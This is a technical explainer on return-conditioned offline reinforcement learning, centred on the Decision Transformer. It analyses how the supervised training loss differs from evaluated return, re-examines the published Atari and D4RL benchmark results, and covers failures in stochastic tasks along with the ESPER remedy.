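# Trained on one objective, scored on another: the train-evaluation mismatch in return-conditioned reinforcement learning

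## What a return-conditioned model is trained to do and how it is scored

Return-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a program to act by using supervised learning, which fits a model to labeled examples. The examples come from recorded attempts at a task, such as playing a video game or making a simulated robot walk, and each attempt is stored with the total reward it earned. During training, the model learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and that total. Afterwards, a user enters a high total and lets the model act, hoping it will earn about that much. Researchers then score the model on the reward it collects, although training reduced a different quantity, its error in predicting the recorded actions.

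In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. In the Atari game Breakout, the state is the picture on the screen, the action is a move of the joystick, and the reward is the points just scored. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the conventional goal is a policy with the highest possible average return. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards from the current step onward. An episode with rewards 2, 0 and 5 has a return of 7, and its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5.

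Agents usually learn by trial and error, which is unsuitable where errors do too much damage. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a robot cannot crash thousands of times and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. *Offline* reinforcement learning therefore uses a fixed set of recorded episodes and allows no new trials. The *behavior policy* is whatever produced the recordings, whether one program, a mixture of programs or a person.

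The simplest way to use such data is *behavior cloning*, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores the rewards. The model therefore copies good and bad episodes alike. *Value-based* methods instead learn a value function, or critic, which estimates the expected return after a given action in a given state, and they prefer actions with high estimates. Offline, the critic may overrate an action that nobody tried, and no new trial will correct the error. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard value-based method, counters this by lowering the estimates for actions that the data do not support.

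### Rewards as commands

Return-conditioned models keep the supervised loss of behavior cloning but also use the rewards. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving rewards to the model as commands to earn a certain amount within a certain time, instead of having it predict them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Supervised learning requires the right action as a label, but an environment provides only a measure of how well the chosen action turned out. The algorithm gets around this by using hindsight, treating any recorded stretch of behavior as a correct execution of the command to earn exactly the reward it did earn.

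The smallest example that Srivastava and colleagues give has four states. From the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only available action gives a reward of −1. An agent with the command "earn 1 in one step" takes the first action. With the command "earn 1 in two steps", it takes the second. It then subtracts the 2 it earned from the command, which leaves −1 to earn in the remaining step, and takes the only available action. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not formally maximize expected returns". To steer the agent toward high returns, they kept only the best episodes in memory and issued commands for slightly more than those episodes had earned.

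Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) arrived at nearly the same algorithm at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, and perhaps explain its logic most clearly. An episode with a mediocre return shows exactly how to obtain that return, even though it is a poor guide to maximizing reward. Their derivation has two parts. Supervised learning fits the actions that go with each return, and a separate step shifts the requested returns upward by giving each return a weight that grows exponentially with its size. Only this second step, and not the supervised loss, pushes the policy toward higher reward.

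### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied return conditioning to offline data with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Their model is the best-known example of the approach. It represents an episode as a sequence of *tokens*, three for each step: first the return-to-go, then the state, then the action. The episode with rewards 2, 0 and 5 becomes

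$$(7, s_1, a_1)\quad (5, s_2, a_2)\quad (5, s_3, a_3)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The network receives the last $K$ steps, so $3K$ tokens; Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for simulated walking robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. A mask hides every token that comes after the point of prediction, so the network cannot simply look up the answer. The return-to-go is the one piece of information about the future that gets through.

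At each state token, the network predicts the action that followed. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the loss is squared error. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also predicting states or returns, so the loss covers only actions. Rewards enter only through the return-to-go.

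At test time no recorded future exists, and the user has to supply the opening return-to-go. This number is the *target return*. The loop then runs like this:

1. The model receives the target and the current state and outputs an action.
2. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward and a new state.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target and adds the new numbers to the sequence.
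4. The cycle repeats until the episode ends. The sum of the rewards is the *achieved return*.

Chen and colleagues set the target at 3,600 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. If the first reward were 3, the model's next target would be 3,597.

In the recordings, a return-to-go of 3,597 therefore means that 3,597 more points followed, but in the test loop it means only that the user wants that many, and the agent may be unable to get them from its current state. Training also provides no rule for picking the target. Chen and colleagues based most of their robot targets on expert performance, but for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, they used half of expert performance because they found that this worked better. They presumably learned this from test runs, since the training loss is the same whatever target the user later requests. For the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, they set the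 target at about five times the best return in the data.

The transformer matters less than Decision Transformer's name suggests. In *Offline RL made easier*, Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) used the same training objective and got competitive results from a plain two-layer network that receives the current state and the desired outcome, but no history.

### The two objectives side by side

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out a notation that fits all of these models. Let $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ be the probability that the model gives to action $a$ in state $s$ when the return input is $g$. Where a model uses the history, as Decision Transformer does, $s$ includes it. Training minimizes

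$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t),$$

with $g_t$ computed from the rewards that the episode actually earned. Evaluation fixes a rule $f$ for the return input, normally the target minus the rewards received so far, and measures the expected return of the policy that results:

$$J(\pi_f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad \pi_f(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s, f(s)).$$

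$L$ sums over states that the behavior policy visited, paired with the returns it obtained, while $J$ averages over states that the model reaches through its own actions, given a return input that the user chose. A model can therefore be accurate on the inputs that affect $L$ and poor on those that affect $J$. This is a *train-evaluation mismatch*, in which improving what training optimizes need not improve what the evaluation measures. The loss is a *proxy objective*, a quantity that people optimize because they expect that improving it will also improve the one they want.

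### What perfect training yields

Suppose the data are unlimited and the network can represent any function. For each combination of state and return, the average cross-entropy splits into two terms. One is the randomness of the recorded actions, which no model can remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the recorded frequencies; it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The minimum of $L$ is therefore the model that reproduces those frequencies, $\pi(a \mid s, g) = P(a \mid s, g)$. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

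$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the behavior policy took action $a$ in state $s$. $P(g \mid s, a)$ is the probability that return $g$ followed when it took that action and then continued as usual, and $P(g \mid s)$ is the overall probability of return $g$ from that state. The perfectly trained model reweights the behavior policy's actions. Actions that led to $g$ more often than average become more probable, those that led to it less often become less probable, and those the behavior policy never took keep a probability of zero.

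Reweighting actions can fall far short of maximizing return. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes the special case in which the return is simply success or failure. In one example, an agent chooses once between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the behavior policy picks each equally often. A model conditioned perfectly on success picks the better option with probability 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one percent of the available improvement, although with enough data it would be easy to learn to pick the better option every time. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, so at its worst the method barely changes the old behavior. But the proof assumes that the model is conditioned on the same success that the evaluation counts. The guarantee doesn't extend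 to numerical targets, since the user can request a bad return and get it.

### One model, several scores

The loss does not determine the score, even in a task with a single decision and no randomness. Suppose the behavior policy took action A and earned 1 in 80 percent of the recorded episodes, and took action B and earned 3 in the other 20 percent. With $g = 3$ the formula gives B a probability of $0.2 \times 1 / 0.2 = 1$, and with $g = 1$ it gives A a probability of $0.8 \times 1 / 0.8 = 1$. The trained model predicts every recorded action with certainty, so its loss is zero, but it earns 3 or 1 depending on which of those returns the user requests.

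If the user requests 2, the formula gives zero divided by zero. No episode returned 2, so no term of the loss involves that input, and a network that responds with A has the same loss as one that responds with B. A real network's response depends on how it happens to interpolate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says that the training objective does not constrain behavior when the target is far above anything in the data.

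The comparison also includes two cruder models that do not use the target. Behavior cloning picks A 80 percent of the time, and the other model picks B 90 percent of the time.

| Model | Average training loss | Target | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect return-conditioned model | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Perfect return-conditioned model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect return-conditioned model | 0 | 2 | anything from 1 to 3 |
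| Behavior cloning | 0.50 | none | 1.4 |
| B with probability 0.9 | 1.86 | none | 2.8 |

The training loss does not determine the score, since the model with the worst loss gets twice the return of behavior cloning, and a higher return than the perfect model gets when its target is badly chosen.

The loss is still relevant. With a target of 3, the perfect model earns the maximum, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this generalizes to deterministic environments, provided that the user requests the best achievable return and the data contain it. The hole at 2 is also avoidable. Schmidhuber also described commands of the form "more than this much", and conditioning on a return above 2 would select B. However, no data would match a request for more than 3.

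### Benchmarks and scores

In practice, researchers estimate $J$ by running the model in a simulator and averaging the returns. D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, includes recordings of the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Its datasets differ in the quality of the behavior policy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, "medium" data came from a policy that scored about a third as high as an expert, and "medium-expert" data combined a million steps from that policy with a million from an expert. "Medium-replay" data contained all the experience an agent collected while training to the medium level. For each of four Atari games, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps, or one percent, of the training history of DQN, an earlier game-playing agent.

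Raw returns vary widely from task to task, so papers report *normalized scores*. On the Atari scale, a random policy scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. In Breakout, the random policy earns 2 points and the professional earns 30, so a model that earns 16 has a normalized score of 50. In D4RL, an expert policy's return defines a score of 100.

Another baseline is *filtered behavior cloning* (written %BC in papers), which imitates only the highest-return episodes and takes no return input. In the example with A and B, keeping the top 20 percent of episodes leaves only B, and the clone earns 3. Chen and colleagues introduced it to test whether Decision Transformer amounts to imitating a good subset of the data. They did not consider it a realistic competitor, because finding the best percentage requires test runs in the environment. Finding the best target return arguably requires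 them too.

### Three gaps

A model with a low training loss can still achieve a low return. In the example, the cause is an unsuitable target. Small errors can also compound. Bista lists poor performance in deployment despite low training loss among the common failures of Decision Transformers, and attributes it to the unfamiliar states the model enters after its first mistakes. Luck in the recorded episodes and a shortage of high returns can make the mismatch worse.

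The achieved return can also differ from the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports a significant gap between the two for several variants of Decision Transformer on D4RL tasks. On HalfCheetah, the requested return had almost no effect on the achieved return. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose. A model that always chose B in the example would earn 3 even when the user requested 1. It would get the top score on a benchmark that measures reward, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a robot to run at a chosen speed.

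Finally, the measured return may not capture what people want, because people write the reward function and can get it wrong. Bista gives an invented example of drones that provide wireless coverage, with a reward that counts service quality and subtracts penalties for energy use and safety violations. One recorded stretch of flight has a normalized return-to-go of 0.72, meets 82 percent of the service requirements and has a violation rate of 0.05. Another has a return-to-go of 0.90 and meets 88 percent of the requirements, but its violation rate is 0.22. If the operator prefers the safer flight, the safety penalty is too low, and a model that achieves exactly the requested return of 0.90 will reproduce the violations along with the service.

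## The 2021 Decision Transformer benchmarks: good scores from a loss that never measures reward

Decision Transformer achieved high scores in its first experiments, although nothing in its training measured the reward it would later earn. Chen and colleagues trained the model three times on each Atari and D4RL dataset, using a different random seed each time. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, so results vary between seeds. For comparison, they trained behavior cloning models and took scores from earlier work for several other methods, of which CQL was the strongest.

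### Atari scores

The table gives normalized scores. The number after ± is the spread across seeds.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Decision Transformer beat CQL on Breakout and Seaquest, came close on Pong and lost badly on Qbert. Neither win is very solid. On Seaquest, no method got three percent of the way from random play to a professional player's score. On Breakout, the lead over CQL was 56 points, while the spread across seeds was 98. The lead also depended on how many past steps the network received. Decision Transformer averaged 267.5 with the last 30 steps, but 183.2 with 10 and 196.7 with 50, both below CQL.

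With a single step of history, the Breakout score fell to 73.9, about half of what behavior cloning achieved with 30 steps and no return input. On this game, then, cutting the history lowered the score more than removing the return did. Chen and colleagues suspect that the history helps because the recordings come from many stages of one agent's training, and several past steps make it possible to identify which stage to imitate.

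### Robot scores

On D4RL, the average over three robots and three kinds of data was 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL. Chen and colleagues also made recordings for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and including these lowers the averages to 69.2 and 54.2. (Setting 74.7 beside 54.2 would nearly double the lead.)

Grouping the scores by kind of data shows a pattern that is not visible in the overall averages. The table leaves out Reacher. Its last column gives scores for filtered behavior cloning, trained on the best 10 percent of episodes. Chen and colleagues did not test this method on all the medium-expert data.

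| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning | Cloning of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 60.6 |
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 | – |

On medium data, the return input added nothing to imitation. This fits the idea that even a perfectly trained model only reweights the behavior policy's actions. A single policy of fixed ability produced all the medium episodes, so a high return gives little information about which action came before it, and the reweighting changes little. In the mixed datasets, a high return identifies the episodes of a better policy, and the gains over behavior cloning are about 40 points in both cases.

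### Why the mismatch did little harm

*When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) describes the D4RL tasks as deterministic and fully observed. In such a task, the same actions from the same state always earn the same return, so a model that copies the actions of a good episode should earn that episode's return too.

The Atari recordings were less orderly. *DQN Replay Dataset*, by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, reports that at every step the game had a 25 percent chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The evaluation code that Chen and colleagues released turns these "sticky actions" off. The model was therefore trained on somewhat random games and tested on more predictable ones, which presumably made it easier to score well by imitation.

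The data also contained episodes worth imitating. Half of the medium-expert steps came from an expert, and Decision Transformer reached expert level on that data. On medium-replay data it scored 62.0, about the same as a clone of the medium policy. In both cases, its average score was close to that of the best policy in the data. Low prediction error is useful under these conditions because a good score requires only accurate imitation of the right episodes.

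Picking the right episodes required information that the loss does not contain. The robot targets, such as 5,000 for Walker, were based on expert performance, which can't be determined from the medium recordings alone. D4RL also uses an expert's return to scale its scores, so for Hopper and Walker the target and the scoring scale came from much the same knowledge. A user with a new task and only old recordings would have to find a target some other way.

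### How much the return input adds to imitation

Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with filtered behavior cloning on the medium and medium-replay data for all four robots. They report an average of 56.7 for cloning the top 10 percent of episodes and 56.1 for Decision Transformer, but the eight Decision Transformer scores they list average 54.9. Most of the gap between 56.7 and 54.9 comes from Reacher's replay data, where filtered cloning scored 33.1 and Decision Transformer 18.0. Without Reacher, filtered cloning averages 61.6 and Decision Transformer 61.7.

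On the robot tasks, the return input seems to have worked mainly as a filter for high-return data. Hopper's replay data are a partial exception, with Decision Transformer scoring 82.7 and the clone 70.6. The clone's average score also depended on the cutoff, falling from 52.7 with the top 25 percent of the data to 49.4 with the top 40 percent and 39.5 with the entire dataset. The clone's training loss doesn't show which cutoff is best. A clone of the medium policy may even have a lower loss, since one policy is easier to predict than a mixture.

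The Atari results look very different. These are raw points:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 76.9 | 10.0 | 22.6 | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| Qbert | 2,215.8 | 1,045 | 2,302.5 | 1,674.1 | 2,464.1 |
| Pong | 17.1 | −20.3 | −16.2 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,129.3 | 521.3 | 549.3 | 758 | 968.6 |

Filtering made the clones worse. In Pong, where the worst possible result is −21, the clone trained on the top 10 percent of episodes lost almost every point. The network had to learn to read the screen as well as choose actions, and the best tenth of the episodes from 500,000 recorded steps per game was probably too little data for that.

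Decision Transformer has a real advantage over filtering because it can learn about the screen from every episode, including the bad ones, and still use the return to tell good play from bad. It also beat the clone trained on all episodes in Breakout and Pong, but the clone had the higher average in Qbert, and the difference in Seaquest was modest. The Qbert ranking could easily be due to chance, since there were three seeds and both averages had a spread of more than 1,500 points.

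### Moving all the reward to the end

Chen and colleagues' clearest win over CQL comes from a test in which they withheld every reward until the last step of the episode and then paid out the total. The states and actions in the recordings stayed the same. They ran the test on Hopper:

| Data | Decision Transformer, original | Decision Transformer, delayed | CQL, original | CQL, delayed | Cloning of the top 10% |
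|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 | 65.9 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 70.6 |
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 | 102.6 |

CQL collapsed when the reward came only at the end of the episode. Its critic learns the value of a step from the immediate reward and its own estimate for the next step. Information about the final reward therefore has to travel backward one step at a time, through an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and errors accumulate on the way.

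Decision Transformer does not need that process, because its input already contains the sum of the rewards. Delaying the rewards turns an episode with rewards 2, 0 and 5 into one with rewards 0, 0 and 7, which changes its returns-to-go from 7, 5 and 5 to 7, 7 and 7. The returns-to-go no longer show how much reward the model has earned so far, but they still separate good episodes from bad ones. The released code therefore keeps the target constant throughout the test episode in the delayed setting.

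This is good evidence against relying on a critic when rewards are rare. It doesn't favor Decision Transformer over filtered cloning, which uses only the episode's total reward and so isn't affected by when rewards arrive. With delayed rewards on the medium data, filtered cloning did slightly better than Decision Transformer. Bhargava and colleagues, who later used the same construction, caution that the final reward depends on everything the robot did during the episode, whereas value-based methods normally assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action. The test may therefore be harder for CQL than a task whose rewards are naturally rare.

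### Clipped rewards in training, raw points in testing

Chen and colleagues also claimed that the model could sometimes go beyond its data. They give Seaquest as an example in the paper, and on their project page they add Qbert and write that the model can "extrapolate outside of the dataset" and achieve higher returns. This would be remarkable for a method that only minimizes its error on recorded actions, but the numbers in the paper's appendix are inconsistent with one another.

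The appendix gives a target of 2,500 for Qbert and describes it as about five times the largest return in the data, which implies a largest return of about 500. Yet behavior cloning, which receives no target, averaged 2,464 points, and a cloned policy can hardly average five times the best score it was trained on. Seaquest has the same problem. Its target of 1,450, again about five times the maximum, implies a maximum of about 290, but behavior cloning averaged 969.

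The two sets of numbers are in different units. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that the rewards in this dataset are clipped to between −1 and 1. The practice goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the DQN agent. During training, every positive reward counted as 1 and every negative reward as −1. Scores differ greatly between games, and the common scale allowed one learning rate to be used for all of them. The final evaluation used the games' real scores. Agarwal and colleagues' description of the dataset does not mention the clipping, so it is easy to overlook.

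Chen and colleagues' released code confirms the mismatch. To prepare the training data, it adds up the clipped rewards stored in the dataset, so the return-to-go is essentially a count of scoring events. At test time, it subtracts the game's unclipped points from the target. Hitting a 7-point brick in Breakout therefore lowers the return-to-go by 1 in the training data and by 7 in the test. Of the four games, only Pong is unaffected, because its rewards are already 1 or −1.

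A later rerun shows how much the units of the dataset's returns can differ from game points. *Decision Transformer vs. Decision Mamba* (Yan, 2024) sampled the same dataset and found a maximum return of 190 for the game Hero. A random policy earns 1,027 points in Hero, so 190 cannot be a trained agent's best score in game points. Yan set the target at five times the maximum, or 950, and Decision Transformer achieved a normalized score of 30.4, or roughly 10,000 points. A run with that score uses up the target early, and the model's return input then falls far below zero.

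In Qbert, the return input can instead be too high. The released code uses a target of 14,000 rather than the appendix's 2,500. Since the average test episode earned 2,216 points, the input would typically have stayed above 11,000, while the recorded returns-to-go never exceeded about 500. The code then passes the input through tanh, which flattens large values, so the network probably received almost the same signal throughout each episode. That would explain why Chen and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two targets, and perhaps also why the return input gave no advantage over behavior cloning on this game.

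The comparison between methods is still valid because the Atari table uses raw points for all of them, but the evidence for extrapolation fails. An achieved return of 1,129 points on Seaquest exceeds a recorded maximum of 290 only if both are in the same units. The lowest-scoring targets in Seaquest, sharks and submarines, are worth 20 points each, so 1,129 points correspond to at most 56 scoring events. If Chen and colleagues took their maximum from the stored rewards, as their code does when it prints the largest return-to-go, the best recorded episode had about 290 scoring events, and the model stayed far below it. The same caution applies to the plots of achieved against target return for these games.

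Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing a new target at every step instead of counting down from an initial one. Their model predicts which returns are likely from the current position, in clipped units, and the program samples from them with a strong preference for high ones. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) replaced this fixed preference with one estimated for each game from the returns of expert episodes. This improved scores across a range of games without further training, so the gain cannot have come from a lower loss.

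### Later comparisons

Lee and colleagues trained a single network on 41 Atari games and reached 126 percent of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101 percent for the training data. The network therefore beat the average of the recordings, which include an agent's early failures, but not necessarily their best episodes. CQL did poorly when trained on all the games at once. Models trained on one game each still performed best, and training took so much compute that Lee and colleagues ran only one seed.

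On the robot tasks, Bhargava and colleagues reran Decision Transformer, CQL and behavior cloning themselves, with five seeds and 100 test episodes for each. With the original rewards, CQL came first:

| Method | D4RL, 2021 | D4RL, rerun | D4RL, rerun with all reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| CQL | 63.9 | 83.6 | 40.8 |
| Behavior cloning | 47.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

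Decision Transformer's score hardly changed between 2021 and the rerun, while CQL's rose by 20 points. Most of that rise came from the medium-replay data, where CQL went from 40.5 to 78.4. One possible cause is that Chen and colleagues copied their CQL scores from the paper that introduced CQL, while their own code downloads version 2 of the D4RL datasets, so the two methods may not have trained on the same data. Whatever the cause, Decision Transformer's 2021 lead on D4RL is weak evidence that supervised training beats learning a critic. The delayed-reward result held up much better. Delaying the reward cut CQL's score by about half and Decision Transformer's by less than one point.

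CQL did not always do best with frequent rewards either. Bhargava and colleagues also tested two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, using recordings from partly trained agents. Decision Transformer succeeded in 89.6 percent of attempts, behavior cloning in 57.2 percent and CQL in 35.2 percent.

Changing the network can affect scores as much as changing the method. Yan compared Decision Transformer with Decision Mamba, which replaces the transformer's attention layers with another kind of sequence network but keeps the same data, loss function and targets. Decision Mamba scored higher on Breakout (367 against 309) and far lower on Hero (7.8 against 30.4). Yan links the pattern to the number of possible actions and the complexity of the images, though twelve games may be too few to separate these causes.

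Bhargava and colleagues also sorted the D4RL episodes by return and trained each method on growing shares of the best ones. Behavior cloning did best on the top 20 to 40 percent and much worse when trained on more. CQL reached its highest score with about 5 percent of the data. Decision Transformer needed about 20 percent, but adding worse episodes never lowered its score, so it doesn't need the carefully chosen cutoff that behavior cloning does. Their main tables use behavior cloning trained on all the data, so Decision Transformer's 39-point lead over it includes whatever cloning would have gained from filtering.

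## When a high return was luck: gambling, Connect Four and 2048

In a deterministic task, a model that copies the actions of a good episode also gets that episode's return. When chance affects the outcome, the same actions may get a much lower return the next time. Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that return conditioning can fail in such tasks even with unlimited data and perfect training.

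### A gamble and a sure reward

Their smallest example is a single choice among three actions:

| Action | Possible returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe action | always 1 | 1 |

Suppose the behavior policy took each action a third of the time, and the user requests a return of 1. The large gamble never pays exactly 1, so the model rules it out. The small gamble pays 1 half the time and the safe action always does. By Bayes' rule,

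$$P(\text{small gamble} \mid g = 1) = \frac{\frac13 \times \frac12}{\frac13 \times \frac12 + \frac13 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

The perfectly trained model therefore gambles a third of the time and earns $\frac13 \times (-2.5) + \frac23 \times 1 = -0.17$ on average, although a sure 1 is available. The other targets are worse:

| Target | What the model does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | large gamble | −5 |
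| 1 | small gamble 1/3, safe action 2/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | large gamble | −5 |
| none (behavior cloning) | each action 1/3 | −2.17 |

Requesting either the highest or the lowest return in the data leads the agent to take the large gamble, because both returns came from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that conditioning on a high return favors actions whose returns have a high upper tail, even if their average return is not high.

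More data does not help, because the episodes that returned 1 contain one gamble for every two safe choices, and a larger dataset only reproduces that ratio more precisely. In this example, a better score requires a worse loss, because the loss measures how well the model predicts which action came before a return of 1, while the score depends on the average return that the action produces. On the episodes that returned 1, the perfect model has an average cross-entropy of 0.64. A model that takes the safe action 99 percent of the time when the target is 1 would earn an average return of 0.965, but its loss would be 1.54. A model that always takes the safe action would have an infinite loss, since it gives the recorded gambles a probability of zero.

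Russo's guarantee still holds here, but only if "success" means a return of exactly 1. Conditioning raises the probability of that return from 50 to 83 percent, but the size of the loss in the remaining cases has no effect on the model. Russo notes that imitating successful episodes reproduces their actions but "cannot re-create the luck".

Russo also describes a way to define success that makes the guarantee apply to the average return, which is what the user wants to raise. It rescales all returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. The success rate then equals the average rescaled return. But the improvement can be small. In the gambling example, this labeling would raise the average return from −2.17 to only −1.69, far less than the ordinary target of 1 achieves.

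A cruder definition of success can therefore work better, up to a point. In a simulation by Russo, an agent chooses among 100 options. Ninety-nine have volatile returns that average 0.5 but are mostly near 0 or 1, while the last has steady returns that average 0.9 and are usually close to it. If success means a return above 0.8, the steady option succeeds about 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile one about 30 percent, so imitating successes favors the steady option. If the threshold is 0.99, the steady option succeeds about 1.5 percent of the time and a typical volatile one about 6 percent, so imitating successes makes the policy worse than it was.

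### Choosing a better target

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use two small examples to distinguish a badly chosen target from a deeper problem. In the first, a safe action earns 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The behavior policy picks each equally often. Only the gamble returns 1, so a model with a target of 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. Lowering the target to 0.9 fixes the problem, but the user has to know that 0.9 is the best achievable average and can't just use the highest return in the data.

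In the second example, both actions earn either 0 or 1. The good action earns 1 with a probability of 0.9 and the bad one with a probability of 0.1, but the behavior policy took the good action in only 10 percent of episodes. With a target of 1,

$$P(\text{good} \mid g = 1) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac12.$$

The good action's rarity exactly cancels its higher success rate. The model earns 0.5, well above the behavior policy's 0.18 but far below the 0.9 from always taking the good action. With a target of 0, the model would take the good action about 1 percent of the time, and the data contain no other returns. So no target makes the model choose the good action more than half the time.

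Making the environment more predictable does not remove this shortfall. If the good action succeeded 99 percent of the time and the bad one 1 percent, and the behavior policy took the good action in 1 percent of episodes, the model would still split its choices evenly. (Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a general bound that includes the amount of randomness, but it depends on how common the target return is in the data.)

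### Which goals a model can reach reliably

The return is only one possible label for a recorded episode. A model could also condition on the final state, or on a label that another network has learned. Paster and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which such a model reaches its goal every time. Let $I(\tau)$ be the label of episode $\tau$ and let $z$ be a label that occurs in the data. A perfectly trained model with target $z$ produces only episodes with that label if, at every step,

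$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, I(\tau) = z) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The right side is the probability of the next state after an action. The left side is the same probability among only the episodes with label $z$. The two are equal when the label carries no information about how the environment responded to the action. They differ for a return of 1 in the gambling example, because the small gamble wins half the time overall but always won in the episodes that returned 1. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so the two sides are equal for every label.

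The theorem also requires the policy to have memory, as a counterexample in *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows. An agent chooses left or right twice, and the label records whether the two choices were the same. All four combinations are equally common in the data, and the environment is deterministic. Given the label "same", a policy that sees only the current state picks left half the time at each step, so its two choices differ in half of its episodes. A policy that remembers its first choice can repeat it. Paster and colleagues accordingly restrict the theorem to policies with memory in an appendix. Decision Transformer has this memory as long as the earlier choice is among its last $K$ steps.

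### Conditioning on the average: ESPER

Given the theorem, one possible fix is to replace the return with a label that describes what the agent did but not how lucky it was. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), learns such labels in three stages.

1. **Clustering.** One network reads whole recorded episodes and assigns them to clusters. A second network predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the state, the action and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters so that they improve the action predictions but are no use for predicting the next state. The two aims pull against each other, which makes the training *adversarial*: the third network learns to exploit any trace of luck in the clusters, and the first learns to remove it.
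2. **Averaging.** Another network learns the average return of the episodes in each cluster.
3. **Imitation.** A return-conditioned model trains as usual, except that its input is the cluster's average instead of the return of the individual episode. At test time the user requests a high average.

In the gambling example, the ideal clusters are the three actions, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. A user who requests a return of 1 now gets the safe action every time. Only the labels have changed. The last stage uses the same loss function as before, but its minimum is now a policy that earns the best possible return.

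ESPER does need to separate skill from luck without being told which is which, and the gambling task is too simple to show whether it can. Paster and colleagues therefore also tested it on two games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four of them, and here the agent's opponent played partly at random. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger numbers, and a new tile appears in a random place after every move. The table gives the best scores each method reached, with 1 as the maximum:

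| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the gambling task, the trained model came close to the −0.17 that Bayes' rule predicts. The difference corresponds to gambling 29 percent of the time instead of 33. CQL solves this task because lucky wins and unlucky losses offset each other in its critic's estimates. On Connect Four and 2048, ESPER beat CQL as well, which suggests imitation can compete with a critic once the labels are free of luck.

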